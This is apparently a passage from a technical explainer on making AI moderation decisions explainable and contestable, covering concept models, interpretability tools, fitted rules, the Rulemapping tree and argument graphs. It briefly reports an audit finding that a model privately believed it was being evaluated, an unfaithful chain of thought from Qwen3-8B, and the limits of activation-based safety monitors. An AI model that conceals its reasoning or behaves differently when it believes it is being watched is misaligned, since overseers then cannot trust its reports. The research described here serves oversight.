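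Some individual cases are still informative. The toxicity model gave "What a load of rubbish!" a 0.93 probability of being toxic, although human raters had judged it harmless. The concepts behind the score concerned negative or dismissive language, so a moderator could object that the writer is dismissing an idea, not insulting a person, which is more useful than saying "this isn't toxic".

Developers can also adjust how much each concept influences a model's decision. In a further experiment, Ranjbar and colleagues froze the trained toxicity model and learned only how strongly each concept should count, plus a small correction for each label. Swapping the identity group mentioned in a comment shifted the model's raw toxicity score by 0.448 on average before the adjustment and by 0.236 afterwards. But F1 on the main label fell from 0.708 to 0.698, and the model became somewhat worse at separating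 toxic comments about identity groups from harmless comments about other things.

### Linking concepts to the text

A concept score alone doesn't show which words produced it. *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) presents CLARITY, a system that combines concepts with highlighting. One component selects short, continuous spans that typically make up about a fifth of the text. A second converts these spans into concept scores between 0 and 1, and a third predicts the label from those scores.

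For the landlord comment, a moderator might find that such a system had selected "people like you should be put down" and skipped "My landlord told me". That would be a good clue to why the reported-speech score was so low, but it wouldn't be conclusive. The representations of the selected words contain information from the rest of the comment, so skipped words can still affect the scores.

CLARITY, built on RoBERTa-large, averaged 92.8 percent accuracy on four datasets of news topics, encyclopedia topics and reviews, compared with 92.9 percent for RoBERTa-large alone. Accuracy dropped by 3.2 percent with only ten concepts, and using more than 50 brought little improvement.

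The concepts themselves are less satisfactory. Bailleux and colleagues found that they worked collectively instead of each representing a distinct feature. Concept_12, for example, scored about 0.87 whichever attribute of a text was considered, and seems to capture general sentiment. In a system that predicts sentiment, such a concept nearly restates the prediction, and a reviewer can hardly dispute "Concept_12" without first working out what it measures. CLARITY also has an optional skip connection, so a reviewer would need to know whether the developer had switched it on.

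The selected spans can also miss relevant information. Bailleux and colleagues attribute 42 percent of the failures in CLARITY's explanations to information that the text only implied and 31 percent to dependence on context. Context matters a great deal for a reported threat.

### Reading a language model's activations

General-purpose language models, including those that write moderation verdicts as text, usually have no concept bottleneck. But researchers have built several tools for turning the models' activations, the numbers that make up their internal representations, into a form people can read.

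A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h as a sum of a few fixed directions, called features:

h ≈ b + a_1 · d_1 + a_2 · d_2 + … + a_m · d_m

Each d_j is a feature, a_j measures how active it is, and b is a constant. Training makes the approximation close while keeping nearly all the a_j at zero. Another model then describes each feature, based on texts that activate it.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. An auditor could give it the activations from the landlord comment and ask, "Is the writer quoting somebody?"

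*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two copies of the language model instead. One copy describes an activation in ordinary prose, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. It doesn't explicitly reward faithful or readable descriptions, yet the descriptions grew more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but its output didn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their findings with independent methods.

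These tools have the same weakness as the toy example of quotation, since information in an activation may not affect the decision. A natural-language autoencoder might describe the landlord comment as "a tenant quoting a threat", and the model might still remove the comment.

### Experiments on real mistakes

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether the three tools help to explain what a model does. For this they needed a large supply of odd behavior with causes that they could check, so they built an automated pipeline:

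1. A target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and picks out behavior that is unexpected and occurs at least 30 percent of the time.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new answers to each version and measures how often the behavior still occurs.
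4. A separate judge rates how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b and changed nothing else, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 answers.

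Apparently the names "max" and "min" led Gemma to treat the parameters as the limits of the range. Other edits supported this explanation. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error occurred about 57 percent of the time. Showing the function without the surrounding code made no real difference, and even a code comment describing each parameter reduced the error rate only to 73 percent. The explanation is specific, and anyone with access to the model can check it and use it to predict the effect of changing the names, although it doesn't describe the computation inside Gemma.

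The same pipeline can expose a misleading chain of thought. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. The show was first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Three tools and no improvement

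Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by 15 or less, and discarded the cases in between. A predictor model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true, once without help and once with up to five queries to one of the tools. This tests simulatability, with the tool's output as the explanation.

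The scores below are for 1,294 claims about Gemma. Each is the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
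| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two of them lowered Gemini's considerably. Karvonen and colleagues also found no gain with a second target model or with more queries. They had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, without success.

To find out why, they examined the natural-language autoencoder. Its descriptions almost always mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but they explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of the 479 edits that changed the behavior, or 0.6 percent. Checking the descriptions of every token, instead of only those the predictor had queried, raised this to 1.2 percent. Vaguer clues appeared for 47 percent of the effective edits and 30 percent of the ineffective ones, but they mostly repeated information already available to the predictor in the conversation.

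An accurate reading of the activations can still mislead. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a live-video site, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing the default stopped this behavior, so Gemma had evidently copied the name from there. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned famous streamers. The predictor concluded, as most people probably would have, that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that the default didn't matter. Its probability for the true claim fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

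The descriptions sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma had wrongly explained a fragment of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimization, and the predictor at first attributed the error to the surrounding code. The descriptions contained nothing about that code and repeated the phrase about optimization at every token, which suggested a memorized association. The predictor's probability for the true claim rose from 0.25 to 0.72. Across all claims, gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

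### Why earlier audits went better

These results are surprising because all three tools had done well in earlier audits. In most of those tests, researchers trained a model to hide something, such as a secret word, and auditors with the tools uncovered it more often than auditors without them. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to where the cause appears. A hidden word appears in the activations but not in the conversation, so the auditor only has to notice something out of place. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually in the prompt, and the auditor has to work out which of the many things in it mattered.

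The landlord comment is an example of the second kind. The reviewer can already see the landlord and the quotation marks, so a reading that includes them adds very little. These tools would be much more useful for examining a model that had learned a hidden tendency to remove complaints about landlords.

Defenders of these tools often say their purpose is to suggest explanations, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of some behavior. They gave two older Claude models only a description of the behavior and asked for five guesses at the cause. The published cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least 60 percent of attempts, and usually in all of them. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest trying to get guesses from a description of the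 behavior before using the autoencoder.

Karvonen and colleagues discuss several limits of their study. Predicting an edit's effect has no practical use in itself, because anyone who can run the model can try the edit. The tools matter most where no edit can provide the answer, such as when an auditor wants to know whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested influenced a model. Failure on the easier cases is only indirect evidence about these harder ones. The predictors could read activations but not alter them, since altering them would have come close to running the experiment. It is also unclear whether the activations lack the causal information or current tools fail to extract it. Newer tools may do better. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results for the J++ lens, which recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than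 its predecessors.

### Training models to predict themselves

Karvonen and colleagues also used their experiments as training data. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether an edit would change its behavior, with the measured result as the correct answer. After training on roughly 40,000 such questions, two Qwen models improved substantially on new cases, including some from a different source. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

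The training carried over unevenly to planted hints, which it hadn't included. In one test, a user gave an opinion about who was at fault in a story, and the model had to judge whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, the smaller Qwen model answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9 percent of those where it hadn't. The larger model still recognized only 11 percent of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

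Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that this is introspection, in which a model draws on private information about its own workings. They trained a Llama model on the data about Qwen, and a Qwen model on the data about Llama. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own.

Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Mayne and colleagues got better results from self-explanations, but mostly for predictions based on tidy tables of facts. Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and strange behavior in open-ended conversations, which are probably more like the decisions that people appeal.

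### How far developers trust the readings

Anthropic, which developed the natural-language autoencoder, relies on such tools more than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that its interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely and towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change at Google DeepMind. One of Lindsey's reasons is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who read only the chain of thought may miss more. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

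That may be good enough for a monitor, because a false alarm only takes up the time of the person who looks into it. But it is a weak basis for an appeal, because a reading that mentions the landlord's words doesn't show whether the quotation affected the decision.

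## Explanations that show the rules applied

A reported-speech score of 0.35 leads to removal only because of a rule. Suppose the reviewer of the landlord comment reads, "Removed because it aims a threat at somebody and isn't reported speech." The platform's software may have run exactly that rule, as the invented system does. Or an analyst may have studied thousands of decisions by an opaque model and found a rule that reproduces most of them. Or a language model may have read the comment and the policy, decided on removal, and cited this clause of the policy in its rationale.

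The term "rule explanation" can refer to the rule that produced the decision, a rule fitted to the model's decisions afterwards, or a clause that the model cites. Only the first is faithful by construction. A fitted rule is a second model, which may or may not match the original. A cited clause is part of a rationale and shares the weaknesses of rationales. For example, a model may cite a clause that has an exception for quotations without having checked whether the exception applies.

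### What a list of applied rules leaves out

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, used several hundred if-then rules to diagnose bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. Doctors could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion, and it displayed the rules involved.

William Clancey, who adapted MYCIN's rules for teaching medical students, argued in 1983 that this kind of answer was incomplete. One example was a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The program could show that it had ruled out the drug because the patient was seven. It couldn't give the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline builds up in growing bones and teeth and can stain the teeth. A doctor needs that reason to judge whether a dangerous infection justifies an exception. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before it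 considered alcoholism. This check was there to keep the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic. The age had no medical significance, but a student reading the rule could easily have looked for a medical reason.

The landlord case has the same gap. The rule pathway shows that 0.35 is below 0.50, but not why the platform chose 0.50 as the limit. A user who sees only the pathway can object that the score is wrong, but they would need to know what the platform was trying to achieve with the limit to object to that too.

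Even the rule that fired can be a misleading answer to the question of why a decision came out as it did. Suppose an engineer rewrites the invented system's rule as an ordered list, in which the first matching rule decides:

1. If reported speech scores at least 0.50, keep the comment.
2. Otherwise, if threat and aim both score at least 0.60, remove it.
3. Otherwise, keep it.

This list makes the same decisions as before. Rule 2 removes the landlord comment, so a simple display would show "rule 2: threat 0.92, aim 0.81". It would omit the incorrect reported-speech score because that score belongs to a rule that didn't fire.

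Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, give several abstract examples of this problem. They also describe the opposite problem, in which a display includes conditions that made no difference. In one small decision tree, the path to the outcome tests five features, although two are enough to guarantee it. In some trees, the path tests every feature when one would be enough. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev recommend computing a minimal sufficient set, which is a set of features that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from it. For the landlord comment, that set contains all three scores. For a comment that the system keeps because reported speech scored 0.90, it contains only that score.

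### The argument for interpretable models

These are problems with displaying rules, and software can fix them because the rules are there to analyze. With an opaque model there is nothing comparable to analyze. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that developers should stop building opaque models for such decisions and explaining them afterwards. The argument has roughly five premises:

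1. A separate explanation can't match an opaque model everywhere. If it did, people could use the explanation as the model and throw the original away.
2. A person who reads one explanation can't tell whether it is one of the mismatches. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time.
3. An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still name factors that the model doesn't use.
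4. People find it hard to combine an opaque model's output with facts that the model leaves out, or to notice errors in its inputs.
5. For structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of previous offences, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

Most of Rudin's examples concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks that didn't follow, since COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so it can help to predict the scores of a model that uses those but not race. The COMPAS score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and judges who don't know this may assume it does. COMPAS also takes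 more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, a defendant's form has about a 73 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) of containing at least one error.

The alternative that Rudin offers is short enough to read out in court. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, if the defendant is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or if the defendant has more than three. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County in Florida, its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimizing

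(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that his age and sex alone produced the prediction. He has no factual error to correct, but his lawyer can easily argue that the rule is unfair. Clancey's complaint about MYCIN also applies here, perhaps more strongly. The people who wrote MYCIN's rules had reasons they could have written down, whereas the CORELS rule came from a pattern in arrest records.

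Rudin suggests a law that would forbid using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

### How often simple rules are accurate enough

Many people reject the fifth premise. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* objects that interpretable models can't adequately handle many real problems, and cites an argument by Watson and colleagues that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. This doesn't directly contradict the proposed law, which applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists, but the two sides disagree about how often that is the case.

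For credit scoring, the evidence favors Rudin. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) describes the work of Hoadley, who designed credit-scoring models. His models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and nothing more complicated improved on them. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) also cites evidence that interpretable models can match opaque ones on tables of data. But *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) reports that hybrid systems, which send some cases to simple rules and the rest to an opaque model, typically become less accurate as the rules handle a larger share of cases.

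A comment's most obvious features are its words, which are poorer inputs for simple rules than the columns of a data table. In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted rules based on the presence of 16 words to several classifiers' decisions. The rules matched a spam classifier's decisions 92.3 percent of the time, but a toxicity classifier's only 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 57.2 percent for always giving that classifier's more common answer. A moderation system can get better features by computing concept scores first, but then the rule depends on scores that may be wrong or leaky.

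### Fitting a rule to an existing model

Most platforms already have an opaque model and want rules that describe it. For single decisions, the researchers who developed LIME proposed anchors in 2018. An anchor is a set of conditions that, if they hold, almost always lead to the same decision. For a text x and a model f, its precision is

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A)

where z is a randomly altered version of the text. The method begins with no conditions and adds them one at a time, running the model on altered texts to estimate the precision of the most promising candidates. It looks for a rule whose precision is at least a chosen level, often 0.95. Among those it prefers the one with the widest coverage, which is the share of texts that meet the conditions.

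For the landlord comment, the anchor might be "contains 'put' and 'down'". A program would keep those words, replace others at random and check whether the system still removes the comment. If it removes 960 of 1,000 versions, the precision is 0.96. But random replacements will often destroy "My landlord told me", and they will rarely add another clear sign that the words are quoted. The exception for reported speech would therefore rarely lower the precision, and the anchor wouldn't include it. If the program altered the text in a different way, the same anchor could fail.

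Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, use concepts instead of words. Their method for single decisions, CLoVE, explains the verdicts of language models that judge whether text is harmful. In their example, a judge wrongly flags the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" CLoVE works in three steps:

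1. A second language model proposes concepts in favor of each possible verdict, such as "cutting off heads" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME picks out the words that most influenced the judge towards each verdict.
3. Another language model discards any concept that those words don't support.

In the resulting explanation, the judge found the question harmful BECAUSE of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, DESPITE the culinary context and genuine inquiry. This format helps a reviewer because the second half lists what the judge may have given too little weight. For the landlord comment, that half might read "DESPITE quoting another person". However, the last step only checks that a concept fits some influential words, and the method doesn't rerun the judge without the culinary context to see whether its decision changes.

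A second method, GloVE, combines many such explanations into a general policy. It groups similar concepts, has a language model suggest a common label for each group, and keeps the label that best covers the group's members. One rule it produced is "harmful IF violent terminology DESPITE sports context". This rule applies when a text contains both violent terminology and at least one concept listed after DESPITE. The judge therefore flags such texts even though they are about sport, rather than exempting them.

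Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two judges and seven datasets, and its rules matched the judges' decisions between 57 and 98 percent of the time. The highest figures are easy to reach on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which consist of harmful requests, because a rule that labelled everything harmful would match any competent judge almost every time. XSTest is more relevant because it includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, much like the landlord comment. Agreement there was 74 percent for one judge and 60 percent for the other.

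### Rules built from a model's internal states

The rules in J-Miner describe a classifier using its own internal states. Gao and colleagues read those states through a lens that translates activations into words from the model's vocabulary. For each text, they note which words the lens finds, whether or not those words are in the text. They keep up to 16 words whose presence differs most between the classifier's two answers, then fit a scorecard to imitate its decisions:

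z = b + w_1 · c_1 + w_2 · c_2 + … + w_16 · c_16

Here c_j is 1 if the lens finds word j and 0 if it doesn't, w_j is the weight of that word, and b is a constant. The scorecard gives one answer if z is above 0 and the other if it isn't.

For the film comment "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", the lens found "amazing" at the word "soooo", as well as "bad" and "worse". The two negative words outweighed the positive one, and both the scorecard and the classifier gave a negative verdict. On average, fewer than 10 percent of such findings matched a word in the text. A reviewer who sees "hate" in an explanation shouldn't expect to find it in the comment, and may wonder what it refers to.

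Scorecards with 16 words agreed with small classifiers on an average of 88.8 percent of decisions across six tasks. Agreement was 98.3 percent for spam, 90.5 percent for toxicity and 75.0 percent for sarcasm. To test whether the words mattered to the classifier, Gao and colleagues deleted the parts of a text where the lens had found the most heavily weighted word. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction about 12 percentage points more often than after random deletions. In one toxic comment, the lens had found "hate" at the words "dark" and "shameless", and deleting them reversed the verdict. The deletion also switched off three other words in the scorecard, so it doesn't isolate the effect of "hate".

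Another of their experiments shows why agreement alone is a poor measure of faithfulness. They trained a separate small model to predict from the text which words the lens would find, and used its predictions in the same scorecards. The predictions were often wrong, but average agreement with the classifiers' decisions rose from 88.8 to as much as 93.3 percent. The version with the highest agreement predicted the lens's findings less accurately than a version with lower agreement. A platform that chose explanations by agreement would therefore have chosen the less accurate account of the classifier's internal states.

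### Where the disagreements fall

An agreement rate also hides which decisions the rule gets wrong. Suppose an opaque moderation model makes 1,000 decisions, of which 900 are clear and 100 are borderline. An analyst fits a rule about threats that ignores quotation. Borderline decisions attract most of the appeals:

| Decisions | Number | Rule disagrees with the model | Agreement | Appeals | Appeals where the rule disagrees |
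|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 5 | 99.4% | 10 | 0 |
| Borderline | 100 | 45 | 55% | 40 | 18 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 95% | 50 | 18 |

The platform can truthfully advertise that the rule and the model agree 95 percent of the time, but for 18 of the 50 people who appeal, the rule would have produced a different decision from the one they are appealing. The platform could catch these cases by running the rule alongside the model and withholding the explanation when they disagree. Cases in which both remove a comment, but for different reasons, would be much harder to catch.

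The J-Miner experiments found something similar in real classifiers. On the 281 test cases that the classifiers got wrong, the rules matched their answers only 66.2 percent of the time. Each task had two possible answers, so the rules gave the right answer in the other third. A rule that gives the right answer can't explain why the classifier gave the wrong one, and wrong decisions are the ones that an appeal should overturn.

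### A law split into questions

If fitted rules are least reliable on appeal, a platform might prefer to use rules to make the decision. Lawyers and programmers have tried this with legislation since at least 1986, when a group at Imperial College turned the British Nationality Act into a computer program. Critics replied that legal language has an open texture. Terms such as "public peace" are vague and depend on context, they argued, so a program can't just look them up. A newer design uses a language model for the vague questions and fixed rules for the logic. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) studies this design. Von Cossel is affiliated with a company called Rulemapping Group.

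The study concerns part of the German law against incitement to hatred. Somebody who knows the law breaks it down into elements and connects them in a tree:

incitement = (incites hatred OR calls for violent or arbitrary measures) AND suited to disturb the public peace AND (targets a protected group OR a section of the population OR an individual because they belong to one)

For each element, a language model receives the post and a short summary of how courts and legal commentaries interpret that element, and must answer yes or no. Ordinary software then combines the answers.

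In the worked example, a post calls ethnic Germans "potatoes" and demands that they be wiped out. It calls for violence, and Germans count as a protected target. But on the interpretation that von Cossel follows, threats against the majority population aren't suited to disturb the public peace, because the majority doesn't face a realistic threat of exclusion. The condition requires every element to be met, so the post isn't punishable under this provision. A reader who disagrees can see which element to dispute.

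The comparison used 868 posts on which two lay annotators had agreed. In one of the baselines, the same language models received the full law, the definitions and a description of how the elements fit together. The prompt told them to examine each element in turn, but nothing forced the verdict to match their findings. This is close to what happens when a model cites a clause of a policy. The table gives precision (the share of flagged posts that were punishable according to the labels) and recall (the share of punishable posts that were flagged):

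| Language model | Precision, fixed tree | Recall, fixed tree | Precision, prompt only | Recall, prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| GPT-o1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

With only the prompt, GPT-4o wrongly flagged about two posts for every one it flagged correctly. A baseline with no definitions had similarly low precision, between 0.28 and 0.37, so giving the models more legal text wasn't enough. The models tended to flag anything offensive. Most baselines, for example, flagged Holocaust denial, which a different part of the same law covers. The tree greatly reduced these false alarms for the first three models while catching more than 80 percent of the punishable posts.

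The models are old, and the labels mostly reflect what laypeople thought after reading guidelines. On a smaller set of 102 posts that an expert labelled, precision with the tree was 0.62 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Mistral Large. Only nine of those posts were punishable, so one mistake could change the figures a lot.

### The opacity that remains

The last three rows are the most useful for judging how opaque the system still is. All six models used the same tree, but recall ranged from 0.14 to 0.91, so the difference must come from the models' answers about the elements. A reviewer can see that the answer on public peace was "no", but not how the model arrived at it.

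Small error rates also compound. Suppose a punishable post needs three "yes" answers, and the model gives each correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all three right is 0.95³, or about 86 percent, so the system misses about one punishable post in seven. Von Cossel accepts that the system cannot recover from a wrong answer about a required element, and that experts can introduce bias when they draw the tree and choose the legal summaries.

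Still, the reviewer is better off than with a single opaque verdict. "Is the writer quoting somebody?" is a narrower question than "Does this comment break the rules?", and most people could answer it for the landlord comment without knowing how the model answered it. The advantage is smaller for an element such as public peace, where two lawyers might disagree. The tree also took about three hours of expert time to draft and another four or five to refine on roughly 50 practice cases.

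### Arguments that count by degrees

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system that uses argument graphs. Each argument in a graph has a strength between 0 and 1 and is connected to the arguments it supports or attacks. The graph can therefore represent a weak reason, which a yes-or-no answer can't do.

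They calculate strengths with a method called DF-QuAD. Suppose a decision starts with a base score b. The supporters' strengths v_1, v_2 and so on combine into

s = 1 − (1 − v_1)(1 − v_2)…

and the attackers' strengths combine into a in the same way. The decision's final strength is then

b + (1 − b)(s − a) if s is at least a

b − b(a − s) if a is greater than s

A platform could use this method for the landlord comment and remove any comment with a final strength above 0.5. The proposal to remove the comment starts with a strength of 0.5. The argument "the writer is threatening somebody" supports the proposal and has a strength of 0.8. The argument "the writer is asking a legal question" attacks it and has a strength of 0.3. The final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75, so the platform removes the comment.

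A reviewer points out that the threat was the landlord's and lowers the supporting argument's value to 0.2. The attacking argument, at 0.3, is now stronger, so the result is 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.2) = 0.45, and the comment stays up. The reviewer can see what the correction does and how large it must be, since any value of 0.3 or less for the supporting argument would prevent removal.

The graph is faithful in the same limited sense as the Rulemapping tree. It fully determines the final strength, but a language model estimates the base scores, and the graph doesn't show why an argument got 0.8 instead of 0.6.

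In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that systems rank several options by the evidence for and against each, and leave the choice to a person. In their simplified medical example, antiviral drugs and antibiotics tie with a score of 0.40, and a bronchodilator scores 0.31. Seeing the tie gives a doctor a reason to look at the evidence, which a single recommendation might not do.

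### Correcting a case and correcting the method

Lowering the supporting argument to 0.2 fixes the decision on one comment, but the next user who quotes a threat may have to make the same appeal. ArgEval avoids this by building general graphs from policy documents before it processes any case. Each argument comes with conditions for when it applies, such as an age range. For a new case, a language model extracts the relevant facts, the software drops arguments whose conditions aren't met, and DF-QuAD calculates the result. Correcting an argument in a general graph therefore affects every later case where that argument applies.

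Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumor. They built graphs for nine treatments from four clinical guidelines and wrote 360 short patient descriptions. They took the correct recommendations from an algorithm they had developed with an oncologist. The best version of ArgEval matched 88 percent of these recommendations, about as many as a language model did when asked directly. Other versions did much worse, and one matched only 44 percent.

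They then took a version with middling results and examined one patient for whom it had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly. For a strong course of radiotherapy, the graph already contained the right objection, that a milder course usually suits elderly patients better, but the supporting arguments outweighed it, so they raised the base scores of the objections slightly and lowered those of the supporting arguments. For surgery, the graph was correct, but the language model had failed to detect that a tumor in the thalamus met the conditions for advising against an operation, so they clarified the descriptions of two of the facts it had to extract. After these changes, the share of correct recommendations across all 360 patients rose from 80 to 88 percent.

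That is a large gain from one patient's case, though the researchers chose the case and knew the correct answers. A mistaken correction would have spread just as widely. If the platform in the landlord case lowered the limit for reported speech from 0.50 to 0.30, it would restore the landlord comment, along with every real threat that scores between 0.30 and 0.50. The platform could correct one score with evidence about that comment alone, but to change the limit it would need evidence about all the comments the change would affect.

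Software can even suggest which weights to change. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that starts from a desired final strength. It calculates how sensitive the current strength is to each connection's weight in the graph, then adjusts the weights step by step until it reaches the target. It worked well on artificial graphs. But it doesn't check whether the target is right, and would look for weights that keep a real threat online just as it would for the landlord comment. A platform would therefore need to test the new weights on other comments before adopting them.

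## Explanations that show the decision boundary

Changing a system's weights or limits moves the line between the comments it removes and the comments it keeps. A reviewer looking at a single case usually wants to know how far that case is from the current line and what would have put it on the other side.

### Threshold, margin and boundary

Suppose a system has only one score, s, and removes a comment when s reaches the threshold t. The margin is

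m = s − t

The decision boundary here is a single point, the threshold of 0.60. A comment that scores 0.92 has a margin of 0.32, and one that scores 0.61 has a margin of 0.01. The system removes both, but the second is a much closer case.

The invented moderation system has three scores, so each comment is a point in a cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. The system removes every comment in a box at one corner, where threat and aim are at least 0.60 and reported speech is below 0.50. The decision boundary consists of the three faces between this box and the rest of the cube. The landlord comment is inside the box, 0.32 from the threat face, 0.21 from the aim face and 0.15 from the reported-speech face. Crossing any one face would keep it up, so its overall margin is the smallest of these distances, 0.15. A comment outside the box may be further from a reversal than its distance from any one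 threshold. If it fails all three conditions, all three scores have to change before the system removes it.

Boundaries can also slant. A lender might give applicants one point for every 1,000 of income and five points for every year in their job, and approve anyone with 40 points. An applicant who earns 28,000 and has two years in the job has 38 points, so the margin is −2. Either another 2,000 of income or another five months in the job would be enough.

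### What a list of reasons leaves out

"Low income and a short time in your job" describes both this applicant and somebody with 10 points. The boundary shows that this applicant's case was so close that one mistyped payslip could have decided it. It also shows which changes would reverse the decision, which meets the last of the four conditions for challenging it, a known effect.

The reviewer can then ask whether such a change ought to matter. If replacing "landlord" with "boss" restored the comment, anyone could see that something was wrong, even without technical knowledge. Software testers also use pairs of nearly identical inputs, because programs often fail where their behavior changes. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) includes a pair in which a program accepts one email address and rejects another that has an extra dot. The pair shows that the dot affects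 the result, but a tester has to know the standard for email addresses to say that it should.

Language models sometimes change their answers in response to details that shouldn't matter. In *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions and added an opening sentence about the patient's age, race and sex. The models' answers changed in 20.3 percent of 5,400 comparisons. These changes don't establish prejudice in every case, because the added sentence could contradict the question (one patient was described as both a 45-year-old man and a 25-year-old woman) and the models' answers can vary from run to run anyway.

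### The nearest case with a different outcome

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people which values led to their result and which other values would have led to a different one. To find those other values, a computer solves

min_x′ max_λ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

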